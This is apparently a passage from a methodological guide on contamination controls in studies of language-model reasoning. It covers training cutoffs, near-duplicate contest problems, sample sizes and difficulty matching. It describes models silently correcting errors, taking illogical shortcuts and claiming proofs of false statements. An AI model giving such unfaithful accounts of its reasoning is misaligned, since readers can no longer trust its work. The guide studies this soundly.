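Testing a closed model soon after a contest makes it less likely that the model has seen the problems. Balunovic and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could, in theory, update a model with the new problems before they test it. But they usually test within hours or a few days of a contest, and they argue that adding new data to a model's training takes much longer than that. They put a warning on their public leaderboard beside any model released after the contest. Testing the same closed model a year later would give a weaker guarantee, even if its name had not changed.

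The Putnam rerun has only the third grade of guarantee. The stated cutoff is good evidence that the exam was not in the pretraining data, but Anthropic could still have used fresh contest problems in post-training that winter. Nothing suggests that it did, though running the same test on weights from before December would have ruled it out.

### A cutoff is not a sharp edge

Even an accurate cutoff date is a poor guide to how much a model learned from the last months before it. In *Dated Data*, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how well models predicted successive versions of Wikipedia articles. They took the date of the version a model predicted best as its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. This date often differed from the stated cutoff, which they traced to the large amount of old text in new web crawls and to deduplication filters that miss copies that differ slightly.

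An effective cutoff therefore cannot replace the date on which the training data ends. It indicates the period that most of a model's knowledge of a source comes from, and a single page from after that period can invalidate a control. But it helps in choosing the old problems for comparison. A model may have seen too little from the last months before its cutoff to have had much chance of memorizing problems from then, and including them would hide an effect of recall.

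The safest design excludes problems from the months between the end of a model's reliable knowledge and its release. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the old problems could come from before January 2025, when its reliable knowledge ends, and the new ones should come from after its release in late September 2025.

Researchers can also test a model's cutoff themselves by switching off search and asking about events from successive months, such as election results or contest winners. If the model correctly gives several results that nobody could have guessed, its training data must extend at least that far. Failure to give them is much weaker evidence that the data ends earlier, because the model may have seen an event without learning it. The test can therefore show that a claimed cutoff is too early, but it can't confirm the claim. Asking the model for its own cutoff is even less reliable, since it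 may repeat a date from text about another model.

### Qwen3 and the missing cutoff

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a small model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. The ideas and results came from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark scores. After training, the model was right on 77.1% of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. If Qwen3's earlier training data included the papers, the model might have memorized some of the winners.

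Mule and colleagues could find no official cutoff for Qwen3, so they gave three other reasons why recall was unlikely. The model saw only a research goal and two descriptions, from which they had removed all results. To memorize the answers, it would have had to store a great many comparisons across 1,918 leaderboards. Before they trained it, the model did no better than guessing.

None of these arguments can replace a release date after the model's training cutoff. A model that saw the results in training can still remember them when they are removed from the question. A paper that introduces a better method usually names the methods it beats, so many of the comparisons may already be stated in print. The untrained model's low score is also hard to interpret. An answer counted only if the model chose the same winner when the two ideas swapped places, and small untrained models often fail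 that test. Fine-tuning could have taught the model how to use knowledge it already had.

Mule and colleagues also tested 52 pairs in which every paper dated from 2025, and considered memorization of these implausible for all the models. One of their trained Qwen3 models got 57.7% of the pairs right and GPT-5 got 48.1%, a difference of five pairs. But Qwen3 has no stated cutoff and its technical report dates from May 2025, so its training data could have included papers from the first months of that year.

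How certain we can be that the pairs were new varies by model. Llama 3.1, which they also tested, has a cutoff of December 2023 and came out in 2024, so all 52 pairs were new to it. They give a cutoff of September 2024 for GPT-5, so the pairs were new to it if that date covers all its training. For Qwen3, only the pairs from after its weights became public are certain to be new.

This suggests treating the release date as the cutoff for any open-weight model without a stated one. Doing so excludes problems from the months before release, but it gives the strongest guarantee that the model cannot have seen the rest. This approach might have left Mule and colleagues with little data, because Papers with Code shut down shortly after they collected theirs.

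### One cutoff for sixteen models

A researcher can also have usable dates but not apply them. Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the 1,000 programming tasks in *DSEffi-Bench* from Stack Overflow questions posted between January 2021 and December 2025. They tested 16 models and, to check whether memorization had affected the results, split the tasks at June 2024 for every model, with 904 tasks before that date and 96 after it. The average share of tasks solved was 3.5 percentage points lower in the later group.

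The split doesn't fit the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page gives August 31, 2025 as that model's knowledge cutoff, and Anthropic gives August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6, so most of the period that Gong and colleagues call "post-cutoff" falls before both models' cutoffs. At best, the questions from the last four months of 2025 were new to these models, or about 20 of the 96 later questions if users posted them at an even rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also among the 16 models, and its training data runs to January 2026, so we can't use its cutoff to show that any of the 1,000 tasks were new to it.

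GPT-5.4 solved 67.6% of the earlier tasks and 60.4% of the later ones. With 96 tasks, chance alone can move a score of 60% by about ten points in either direction, so it may explain the whole drop. A larger sample split at the same date wouldn't help much, because the model could still have seen most of the tasks in both groups. Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on both groups (61.4% and 60.4%), but this isn't evidence against memorization, since the model may have memorized tasks in both.

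The same split can be a real control for older models. The paper introducing DeepSeek-Coder-33B dates from January 2024, so the later tasks were all new to the model. It solved 17.5% of the earlier tasks and 17.7% of the later ones, so there is no sign that recall helped, although it solved only 17 later tasks in all. The average drop of 3.5 points combines comparisons like this one with others that can't test memorization.

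Gong and colleagues present the split as a sensitivity check and say that it doesn't remove the concern about contamination, because the later group is small and all the posts are public. The mismatch with the models' cutoffs is a more basic problem. They could easily have reduced it by giving each model its own split date, though for some models they would then have had to report that the benchmark contains too few new tasks to run the control, or none.

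### Old problems in new exams

Even if a model's weights certainly existed before an exam, the model may still have seen one of the exam's problems if somebody had posed the same problem years earlier.

This happened with the 2025 AIME. Soon after the first half of the exam, a researcher was surprised that small models had solved between a quarter and half of the new problems, since models of that size struggle to multiply three-digit numbers. The researcher used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes a report, to check whether similar problems were already online. It found the first problem of the exam on Quora, a general question-and-answer site.

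That problem asks for the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. In base *b*, these numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Since

9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56,

The number *b* + 7 has to divide 56. Since *b* is above 9, *b* + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so *b* is 21 or 49 and the answer is their sum, 70. The Quora question asks in which bases *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. Someone who remembered its answer would only have to discard the bases of 9 or below and add up the others.

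Suppose a model writes 54 instead of 56 in the equation and then states that *b* + 7 must be 28 or 56. Neither number divides 54, so a judge would record a silent correction. The model could have recalled the right numbers from the Quora page, but a researcher who looked only at dates would rule out recall because the exam is newer than the model.

Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research to search online for problems similar to those in two 2025 contests, the AIME and the HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. They found versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems, mostly on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The AIME count is surprisingly high, given that they chose contests partly because the organizers check problems for originality. They concluded that the matches were mostly easier problems and did not affect the overall results.

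For a ranking of strong models, that is probably right, because the best models solve the easy problems whether or not they saw an older version in training. But Balunovic and colleagues did not publish scores with the eight problems left out, and their conclusion doesn't apply to a study of how models reason. Such a study keeps only solutions with correct answers, and a weak model's correct answers are mostly to easy problems. The smallest model in their results, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 20% on the AIME, or about six of 30 problems. All six could in principle be among the eight with older versions online.

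The matches also differ in how much they would help a model. One is a question on Wyzant, a tutoring site, about a circle of radius 10 inscribed in an isosceles trapezoid of area 510. The corresponding AIME problem has the same figure with a radius of 3 and an area of 72, but asks for a different quantity. In both, the height is twice the radius, and dividing the area by the height gives the average of the two parallel sides, which is 25.5 on Wyzant and 12 in the exam. A model that remembered the older solution would know how to begin but would still have to work out every number.

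A model that solves a variant of something it has read is arguably still generalizing. The researcher who found the Quora page had some sympathy for this view, but also suspected that reinforcement learning may sharpen a model's memories along with its mathematical skills. The argument has some force in a study of whether models can solve contest problems, since human contestants also prepare with old problems. In a study of silent corrections, its force depends on whether the model could have remembered the corrected value. The Quora page can explain the 28 and the 56, but the trapezoid question can't explain how a 12 appeared after a wrong step.

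Researchers should therefore search for near-duplicates of every problem, not just for its exact wording. A search for the numbers 17 and 97 would have missed the Quora version, which doesn't mention them, but a search for the underlying algebra could have found it. Researchers also need to date each match, because a page posted after the model's weights were final can't have been used to train it. No search can prove that a problem has no older version, since much of what developers train on is private or hard to find. If the training data is open, as with Olmo 3, researchers can search it directly. They can also test the model's behaviour for signs of memorized text, whether or not the data is open.

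Marking the problems that match earlier ones is better than dropping them without comment. If the silent corrections all occur on marked problems, recall remains the leading explanation even though the exam was new.

### Answers that arrive during the test

A model that can search the web may find the answer while it is working, even if its weights date from before the exam. Solutions to well-known contests appear on public forums soon after the exam. A model could make an error in its steps, read the right value on such a page and continue with it. A researcher who saw only the written solution could not distinguish this from a silent correction.

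Other tools are less of a problem. Balunovic and colleagues tested models on problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems usually require programming, and let each model run Python and C++ programs in a sandbox (a closed environment) up to 20 times per problem. A program without internet access can't look up a solution. But it can compute a value that never appears in the model's written steps, so a study of silent corrections has to record what each program returned.

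Documents that the researcher supplies can also leak answers. In one part of their study, Alebachew and colleagues let the models search local copies of the software projects that the questions were about. They selected those projects in June 2025, two months after the last possible question in their data. If a developer had read a question and fixed the code in response, the copy could have included the fix. This may be acceptable for their purpose, which was to see whether access to the code helps, but it means that a model could have had access to the answer even when the question was asked after its cutoff.

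The simplest precaution is to use the model without tools, through an API or on the researcher's own computers. Chat applications are a poor choice because some search the web without being asked. If the study needs web search, the researcher should save every query and every page the model opened, and set aside any rollout in which it reached a page about the exam.

### What to report

A reader can judge the control only if the paper gives the following details:

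- the date on which each problem first became public, and the date of the first public solution if it differs
- the exact version of each model, its release date and the dates of the test runs, plus the hash and download date for open weights
- the stated cutoff, where the developer published it and whether it marks the end of the training data or of reliable knowledge, or a plain statement that no cutoff exists
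- the number of new problems for each model separately, with the grade of guarantee that applies
- how the researchers searched for near-duplicates, when they did so, what they found and how the results change without those problems
- which tools and documents the model could use, whether it had internet access and where the logs are

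## Finding new problems and deciding how many are enough

For a model released in early June 2025, few new contest problems were coming up. The spring contests had finished, and July would add six problems from the IMO and ten from an international contest for university students. Balunovic and colleagues collected 162 problems from seven competitions for the 2025 edition of MathArena. Of these, 136 came from five contests held between February and May, six from the IMO, and 20 from Project Euler. The researchers attribute the collection's small size to a shortage of annual contests that still challenge the best models.

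Researchers can also find new problems outside mathematics contests. The table compares the main sources by how many problems they supply and how easily someone can judge a model's reasoning on them.

| Source | New problems | Form of the answer | Judging the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer contests (AIME, HMMT and two others) | 130 in 2025 | A number or expression | Most steps are calculations that a reader can check |
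| Proof contests (US olympiad, IMO, Putnam) | 24 a year | A proof | Needs experts |
| Programming contests | New contests most weeks | A program | Tests check the program but not the explanation |
| Admission tests (the LSAT, for US law schools) | 77 questions a year | One of five options | Feasible where official explanations exist |
| Results from new research papers | 143 in five months | A number, formula or mathematical object | Needs specialists |
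| False versions of such results | 87 in three months | A "proof" or a refusal | Every "proof" must contain an error |
| Forecasts of future events | No fixed limit | A probability | The outcome reveals little |

### Contests with a final answer

To study silent corrections, a researcher needs problems with one definite answer that a model is unlikely to reach by luck. Suppose a model makes an error in one solution out of ten and picks its answer at random in those cases. On a test with five options, 2% of its solutions would contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer, which is about the highest rate of silent correction that Arcuschin and colleagues measured. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the figure would be 0.01%. Real guesses are not spread evenly over that range, but AIME still has a large advantage over a five-option test.

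Checking the final answers takes little work. *Beyond Benchmarks*, the 2026 paper on MathArena's expansion, describes a program that reads each answer and a language model that checks the result. It reports that the two disagree on fewer than 1% of answers, which a person then reviews. Someone still has to examine the steps, but in these contests many steps are calculations with a clear correct value.

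The main drawback is that the best models now make few errors on these contests, which leaves them little to correct. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the 2026 HMMT. The contests are therefore better suited to studying weaker models, including many of the open-weight models whose full chain of thought is visible.

Project Euler adds about one problem a week, and its problems are harder. But MathArena now allows up to 200 program runs per problem, and because so many values come from programs, these problems are a poor choice for studying silent corrections.

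### Proof contests

Proof contests suit the study of illogical shortcuts because their graders look for missing justifications. But only problems with an answer to find are suitable, since a shortcut has to lead to a correct answer and "prove that" problems already give the conclusion. Problems that ask for all solutions, such as Putnam 2024 A1, are suitable because a model can find the correct answer without proving it.

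Grading the proofs takes the most work. For the 2025 olympiads, Balunovic and colleagues had two people grade every solution independently. For the 2026 US olympiad, the MathArena team had three models grade first and then reviewed all the solutions by hand. The models' combined scores were nearly the same as the final ones, but an individual model's scores could be far off. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs earned 47.0% after human review. GPT-5.4 also gave them 47.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 58.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%.

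Using more model judges doesn't necessarily help. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 points out of 42. The system's own judges and a separate panel of models had both scored it at about 32. The whole difference came from two problems on which both sets of judges credited proofs that the official graders gave one point out of seven. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. Judging is even harder in a study of shortcuts, because the judge has to find the faulty step as well as give a mark.

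They also published 200 new olympiad-level problems created with Titu Andreescu, a mathematics professor. The US olympiad, the IMO and the Putnam together would take more than eight years to supply that many. Because the problems are public, they are a control only for models whose weights were fixed before the release.

### Programming contests and forums

Programming sites hold contests so often that new problems are rarely scarce. LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues presented in 2025, collects dated problems from these contests so that researchers can select those released after a given model's training cutoff. A correct program is hard to guess, and researchers can quickly test whether a model's program works.

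The tests don't show whether the model's explanation matches the program. Suppose a model writes that a loop should run up to *n*, but its code correctly stops at *n* − 1. This could be a silent correction or a careless description, and there is no wrong number to show which, as there is in the pen problem. Programming contests are therefore better for measuring whether recall raises scores than for counting corrected errors.

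Forums are a less dependable source. Gong and colleagues built DSEffi-Bench from 17,257 Stack Overflow posts, which yielded 1,000 tasks after two rounds of filtering by a language model, a quality check by another and hand-written solutions. Of these tasks, 96 come from after June 2024, or about 5 a month, compared with about 22 a month before. The selection rules may explain part of the drop. They required an accepted answer, at least one vote and 50 views, and newer posts have had less time to collect these.

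### Exams with answer options

The Law School Admission Council publishes one past LSAT a year. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave the 77 questions of the April 2025 test to eight thinking models, all with stated cutoffs before that month. Kimi K2 Thinking answered every question correctly. A model with 7 billion parameters got 55.8% right. If it either knew an answer or chose at random among the five options, about one in five of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

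Such luck makes the LSAT useless for studying silent corrections, but the test has some value for studying shortcuts. For two older tests, Ku scored models' reasoning against official explanations of why each option is right or wrong. A model earned one point for each option it classified correctly and another if its reason matched the official one. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores averaged 0.89 for reasoning that led to the right answer and 0.47 for reasoning that led to a wrong one. The same method could identify solutions that reach the right letter for a bad reason, but it requires the reasoning itself, and three of the eight models showed only a summary.

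Licensing exams for doctors and lawyers are harder to use. The organizations that run them tend to reuse questions and so keep recent ones secret. An exam held after a model's cutoff may also contain questions that candidates have been discussing online for years.

### Questions from new research papers

New mathematics papers appear every day, and a research result is less likely than a contest problem to have an older version on a forum. ArXivMath, one of MathArena's research benchmarks, turns results from the abstracts of recent papers into questions with a definite answer. A language model drafts the questions and checks, among other things, that nobody could derive the answer from earlier work, and then a team member reviews them. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) gives the monthly yield from December 2025 to April 2026 as 17, 23, 32, 30 and 41 problems. The average pace would give about 340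 a year, more than twice MathArena's collection for 2025.

The problems are also hard enough that strong models make mistakes. GPT-5.5 solved 74% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58%. *Beyond Benchmarks* explains that the models work without tools because a web search could lead them to the paper. Few people can judge the steps, however, which makes the problems difficult to use in a study of reasoning. A researcher would also have to remove questions whose answers are easy to guess, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with the old Putnam problems, and check whether the result had appeared earlier in a talk or a draft.

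BrokenArXiv uses the same supply of papers to test whether models claim to prove false statements. It takes a result from an abstract and changes it so that it must be false if the original is true, for instance by reversing an implication. The model is then asked to prove the altered statement. It passes if it identifies the statement as false or admits that it has no proof, and fails if it claims a proof. GPT-5.5 passed on 71.7% of the statements, GPT-5.4 on 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4.5%. A language model can grade the responses almost perfectly because it only has to check whether each one claims a proof.

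Every claimed proof of a false statement contains an invalid step, so a researcher can collect examples of bad reasoning without having to search for them. But these responses contain neither silent corrections nor illogical shortcuts, because both require a right answer. Contamination also has the opposite effect here, since a model that remembers the paper is more likely to notice the change, which would make false proofs rarer.

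*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) lists other collections of this kind. LemmaBench rewrites lemmas, the intermediate results in a proof, as self-contained statements. First Proof publishes batches of ten questions that arose in mathematicians' own research and whose proofs had not yet appeared. OpenConjecture gathers conjectures, which are an excellent source of new problems but poor for studying silent corrections, because nobody can tell whether a model's answer is right until someone settles the conjecture.

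### Forecasts

Questions about events that happen after the model's weights are final give the best protection against recall, because the answers did not exist during training.

However, the outcome is weak evidence about the reasoning. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March, partly because it has misread last year's inflation figure. If the bank cuts rates, the forecast looks good, but the error may have made no difference or may have pushed the model towards the right answer by luck. If the bank had not cut rates, even a perfectly reasoned 70% would have looked bad. A yes-or-no question is also easy to guess, and the steps in a forecast have no single correct value that a silent correction could restore.

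Forecasts are more useful for questions that a judge can answer without knowing the outcome, such as whether the model's arithmetic is right or whether its final probability follows from the reasons it gives. Scores over hundreds of forecasts can show whether a model predicts well, but not which of its arguments were sound.

### The newest models have the fewest problems

Researchers usually want to study the latest models, for which the fewest new problems exist. All 96 later tasks in DSEffi-Bench were new to an old coding model, but most were not new to GPT-5.4. New questions were also scarce in *ORQA*, a test of professional knowledge for which Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) wrote 480 multiple-choice questions from the websites of regulators, licensing boards and professional associations. To check for contamination, they compared each model's accuracy on questions whose source appeared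 before its cutoff with its accuracy on questions whose source appeared after it.

Krishnan and colleagues could not date 261 of the 480 questions. They dated another 133 from what they knew about the website, and only 86 had a date in the web address. This left three post-cutoff questions for GPT-5.4. The model answered each three times, so its reported accuracy of 77.8% means seven right answers out of nine. The true number of post-cutoff questions may be even smaller, because Krishnan and colleagues put the model's cutoff in June 2025, while OpenAI gives the end of August.

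Fourteen of the 15 models did at least as well on the post-cutoff questions as on the older ones, which Krishnan and colleagues take as a sign that memorization did not inflate the scores. But the questions mostly ask for specific facts, such as an exposure limit for an anesthetic gas, and the models could not look anything up. A model can't know a limit set after its training ended. If it answers such questions well, either the answer options made the correct one easy to guess or the fact is older than the page it came from. A regulator's page from 2025 can restate a rule from 1995, so researchers need to date the fact as well as the source for questions like these.

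The planned new set of questions would draw only on sources published after the newest model's cutoff. It would need many more than three questions, and how many more depends on what the researcher wants to show.

### How many correct answers a study needs

Showing that a behaviour occurs at all on new problems takes the fewest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of silent corrections on the older MATH problems was 1.85% of correct answers. If the true rate on new problems is *p* and a study collects *n* independent correct answers, the chance of seeing at least one case is

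1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1.85%, the chance reaches 95% at about 160 correct answers. At DeepSeek V3's rate of 0.44% on the same problems, it takes about 680. A model that solves half the problems needs twice as many problems to produce that many correct answers. The judge used to estimate both rates may also have flagged sound solutions, in which case the true rates are lower and the study has to be larger.

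By the same arithmetic, a researcher who finds zero cases in *n* independent answers can rule out, at the 95% level, rates above about 3 divided by *n*. Finding zero cases in 100 answers is still consistent with a rate of 3%, well above the rate on old problems. With 160 answers, the limit is about 1.9%.

A year of contests almost reaches that number. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, averaged 89.3% on the 130 final-answer problems in MathArena's 2025 collection, or about 116 correct answers. If 1.85% of its correct answers were cases, one answer per problem would give an 89% chance of seeing at least one. But OpenAI released the model in August 2025, after all four contests, so a strict control could use none of those problems.

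Showing that recall raises the rate is much harder, because it means comparing two small percentages. Suppose the rate is 1.85% on old problems and 0.9% on new ones. The usual formula for the number of correct answers in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. Each group then needs about 2,350 correct answers, with roughly 43 silent corrections expected among the old problems and 21 among the new. The four final-answer contests would take 18 years to supply that many problems, even for a model that solved them all. At its current pace, ArXivMath would take more than nine years to supply enough for a model that solves 74% of its problems.

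Old problems are plentiful, so the old group can be larger than the new one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 9,600 correct answers on MATH. With an old group that large, about 1,500 correct answers to new problems would be enough for the same comparison, but contests can't provide nearly enough problems to reach that number.

Common behaviours need much smaller samples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used an illogical shortcut in about 19% of its correct answers to old Putnam problems. Detecting a fall to half that rate would take about 210 correct answers in each group, less than a tenth of the number needed for silent corrections. For a rare behaviour, a researcher with a few hundred new problems should aim to show that it occurs on them, rather than promise to compare rates.

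### Why more rollouts don't replace more problems

An easy way to get more answers is to run the model several times on each problem. The calculations above assume independent answers, though, and rollouts on the same problem are usually alike. If a problem invites a particular shortcut, the model may take it nearly every time. A common correction is

n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of rollouts, m the number per problem and ρ the correlation between two rollouts on the same problem. If ρ is 0, the problem makes no difference and every rollout counts in full. If ρ is 1, all rollouts on a problem turn out the same, and only the number of problems matters.

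For their rerun on the 2024 Putnam, Arcuschin and colleagues report 91 rollouts with correct solutions on ten problems, or 9.1 per problem. They don't report ρ. If it was 0.5, then

n_eff = 91 / (1 + 8.1 × 0.5) ≈ 18.

So the 91 rollouts would carry about as much information as 18 independent solutions. If ρ were 0.1, they would carry about as much as 50. More rollouts would hardly help in the first case, because n_eff can't exceed the number of problems divided by ρ. With ρ at 0.5, ten problems can provide at most as much information as 20 independent solutions, however many rollouts are run.

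Published error bars often ignore the correlation (ρ) between a model's answers to the same problem. Balunovic and colleagues ran each model four times on every problem and calculated their margins as if all the answers were independent. GPT-5 scored 91.25%, plus or minus 2.4 percentage points, on 520 answers to 130 problems. If ρ were 0.5, those answers would give as much information as 208 independent ones, and the margin would be 3.8 points.

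*Beyond Benchmarks* keeps the simpler formula, which was better calibrated than more complex ones in the paper's simulations. A researcher who only wants to predict how a model would score if it took the same exams again can treat the problems as fixed, and the formula's margin of error is then wide enough. But researchers studying how models reason usually want to draw conclusions about problems that weren't on the exam, and for that the number of problems matters most.

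A better way to calculate the margin is to resample whole groups of related answers instead of single answers. Krishnan and colleagues grouped answers by occupation, because questions about the same job have similar content. In a study of contest problems, each group would be one problem with all its rollouts. With only ten problems, even this method is unreliable, and it is safest to report the result for each problem separately.

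Extra rollouts on the same problem give more chances to catch a rare behaviour, which helps if a single clear case would answer the question. They can also show whether a model restores the same right value every time, even when its errors differ, a pattern that would be worth investigating as possible recall. With a fixed budget, though, one rollout on each of 100 problems is nearly always better than ten rollouts on each of ten.

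### A fall from 6.6% to zero

*Token Budget Saturation* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026), a study of how long models need to think, draws a conclusion about memorization from 19 solutions. The study gave a small thinking model 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, with a limit of 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem. The model was still reasoning when it reached the limit on 76 problems, and five of these unfinished solutions (6.6%) were counted as correct.

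Oladri and colleagues then repeated the test on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. This time 19 solutions were unfinished and none was correct. They write that the 6.6% "likely reflects partial memorization of answer values" and that the effect disappears on new problems.

The counts agree with the paper's other figures. The model finished 124 of the old problems and got 112 right, and adding the five unfinished ones gives 117 out of 200, the reported 58.5%. The exam took place after the model was trained, because DeepSeek published the model's weights in January 2025, a few weeks before the exam.

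But 19 unfinished solutions are too few to show that anything disappeared. If the true rate had stayed at 6.6%, the chance of no correct answers among them would be 0.934¹⁹, or about 27%. The 6.6% is only an estimate from 76 solutions, and Fisher's exact test, which allows for this, gives a chance of 32%. At a true rate of 6.6%, the chance of no correct answers would fall below 5% with about 44 unfinished solutions. If the model failed to finish as often as it did in 2025, getting that many would take about 70 new problems, more than two years of AIME exams.

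Oladri and colleagues' repeat run gives another reason for doubt. In an earlier run on the same 200 old problems, 10 of 87 unfinished solutions (11.5%) were correct. In the later run, the rate fell to 6.6% with the same model and problems. They attribute the differences between the runs to sampling variability, but they had set the model to choose the most likely token at every step, which should remove most of the randomness. Whatever the cause, the rate changed by almost five points without any change in what the model had memorized.

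Difficulty could also explain the zero. In the earlier run, none of the 41 unfinished solutions to the hardest third of the old problems was correct, although the model could have memorized those answers too. If the 2025 exam was hard for this model, we would expect few correct answers with or without recall. The breakdown by difficulty doesn't match the totals, so it needs some caution. Ten correct answers among the other 46 unfinished solutions would be 22%, but the rates given for the easy and medium problems are 18.2% and 11.1%.

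A right answer in an unfinished solution doesn't have to come from memory either. The grading program looked for a boxed result and then for phrases such as "the answer is", so a model that had worked out the answer halfway through and used its remaining tokens to recheck it could be marked correct.

The main result of the comparison is much stronger. On the 2025 exam, all 11 finished solutions were correct and all 19 unfinished ones were wrong. Thirty problems are enough to show a difference that large, so finishing is associated with being correct on a new exam. Older versions of the problems online may have helped the model with some of the 11, since Balunovic and colleagues found such versions for eight of the exam's problems.

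Reading the five unfinished solutions would test the claim about memorization sooner than waiting for two more exams. Memory isn't needed to explain a correct number that appears after a sound calculation, but it becomes a much better explanation when nothing leads up to the number, as with the 28 in Gemini's solution to the 1997 Putnam problem.

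## Making old and new problems equally hard

A model may do worse on a new exam because it remembered the old one or because the new one is harder. Memory raises scores on old problems, so in a study of scores, the effect of a difference in difficulty can be mistaken for recall only if the new exam is harder. In a study of how models reason, this can also happen if the new exam is easier.

### How difficulty changes the behaviour

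The table gives invented results on four exams for a model that remembers none of the problems. Some of its solutions contain an error. The model silently corrects some of these errors, and the rest lead to wrong answers.

| Exam | Solutions with an error | Errors silently corrected | Correct answers | Silent corrections among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 10% | 91.0% | 1.1% |
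| New and easier | 1% | 10% | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| New and harder, errors stay fixable | 40% | 10% | 64.0% | 6.3% |
| New and harder, errors spread | 40% | 1% | 60.4% | 0.7% |

Silent corrections almost vanish on the easier exam, where the model makes hardly any errors to correct. They also become rarer on the harder exam where errors spread, because most errors there make the answer wrong. In both cases, silent corrections are more common on old problems than on new ones, as we would expect if the model recalled the old problems, although this model has no memory of either. The rate of silent corrections also changes much more than the score does. The easier exam raises the score from 91% to 99% but cuts the rate of silent corrections to about a tenth.

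Differences between real problem sets can be as large. Arcuschin and colleagues assumed that their five models had seen both GSM8K and MATH in training. Yet on MATH, the harder collection, four of the models made silent corrections at least 14 times as often as on GSM8K, and the fifth made none on GSM8K. If a researcher had used MATH as the old set and a new grade-school exam as the control, silent corrections would have seemed to disappear on the new problems.

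Whether an error spreads depends on the kind of problem as well as its difficulty. Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), a blog post about the first half of that exam, describes a problem that requires listing every set of four different digits from 1 to 8 with a sum of 18. In one of its four attempts, OpenAI's o3-mini listed eight sets, three of which add up to 17. The final count depends on the whole list, so the answer was wrong. In the pen problem, by contrast, a model can write 86 and still continue with 84. An exam with many counting problems will therefore yield fewer silent corrections than one with many short calculations, even if both are equally hard for models.

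Harder problems also change how models write. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave thinking models puzzles of adjustable difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving a stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but past a certain difficulty they wrote less and failed. On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking tended to find the right solution early and then explore wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it found the right solution only after many wrong attempts. Greater difficulty can therefore make wrong steps before a right answer more common, even if memory plays no role. Longer solutions also give the judge more steps to flag by mistake.

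Keeping only solutions with correct answers, as studies usually do, makes all this worse. On a hard problem, the few solutions that remain may be very different from the rest. Lemmata gives an extreme case from the 2025 AIME, where OpenAI's o1 got the right answer to Problem 14 only once, by luck and with completely wrong reasoning. In a study that kept only solutions with correct answers, o1's reasoning on that problem would appear to be always bad.

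Researchers can make the comparison less sensitive to difficulty by reporting how many solutions contain an error and, separately, what share of those errors the model silently corrects. The imaginary model corrects 10% of its errors on three of the four exams, which shows that its habits have not changed, although the share of correct answers that contain a silently corrected error ranges from 0.1% to 6.3%. With this method, researchers have to look for errors in the wrong solutions too. The method also doesn't help when errors on the new exam are harder to recover from, so the problems themselves still need to match.

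### Human scores as a yardstick

Old and new contest problems are easier to match for difficulty because thousands of people take the contests. Balunovic and colleagues used human results to correct for difficulty when they compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME and HMMT.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that students at the 90th percentile solved 60% of the problems on the 2025 exam and 50% on the 2024 exam. A model that scores 60% on the 2025 exam should then score about 50% on the 2024 exam. Repeating this for every percentile gives a line on a chart with 2025 scores on the horizontal axis and 2024 scores on the vertical axis. A model above the line did better on the 2024 exam than its 2025 score predicts.

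On the AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points above the line. QwQ-Preview-32B, an open-weight thinking model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points above it, which Balunovic and colleagues call extreme contamination. The gap was much smaller on HMMT. They think this is because HMMT is less well known, so its problems are less likely to end up in training data.

The result for QwQ is convincing. Forty points on a 30-problem exam is 12 problems, and a difference between the two exams can't easily explain a gap that large, because the other models took the same exams and stood much closer to the line. The evidence for the other models is weaker, because a gap of ten points is only three problems. For a model that solves about 70% of such problems, chance in the choice of problems can move the difference between two exams by more than 20 points in either direction. Finding the gap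 in many models adds little evidence, since they all faced the same 60 problems. If the 2024 exam happened to suit language models, they would all have ended up above the line. The smaller gap on HMMT makes a general pattern across the two years less likely, but it can't rule out luck on one contest.

The method also assumes that the human entrants were equally able in both years. Students qualify for the AIME through earlier contests, so a change in those contests or their pass marks could change who takes it. If the 2025 entrants were stronger, a student of a given rank would have scored higher that year even if the exam was no easier. The line would then be too low, and models that had memorized nothing would appear above it.

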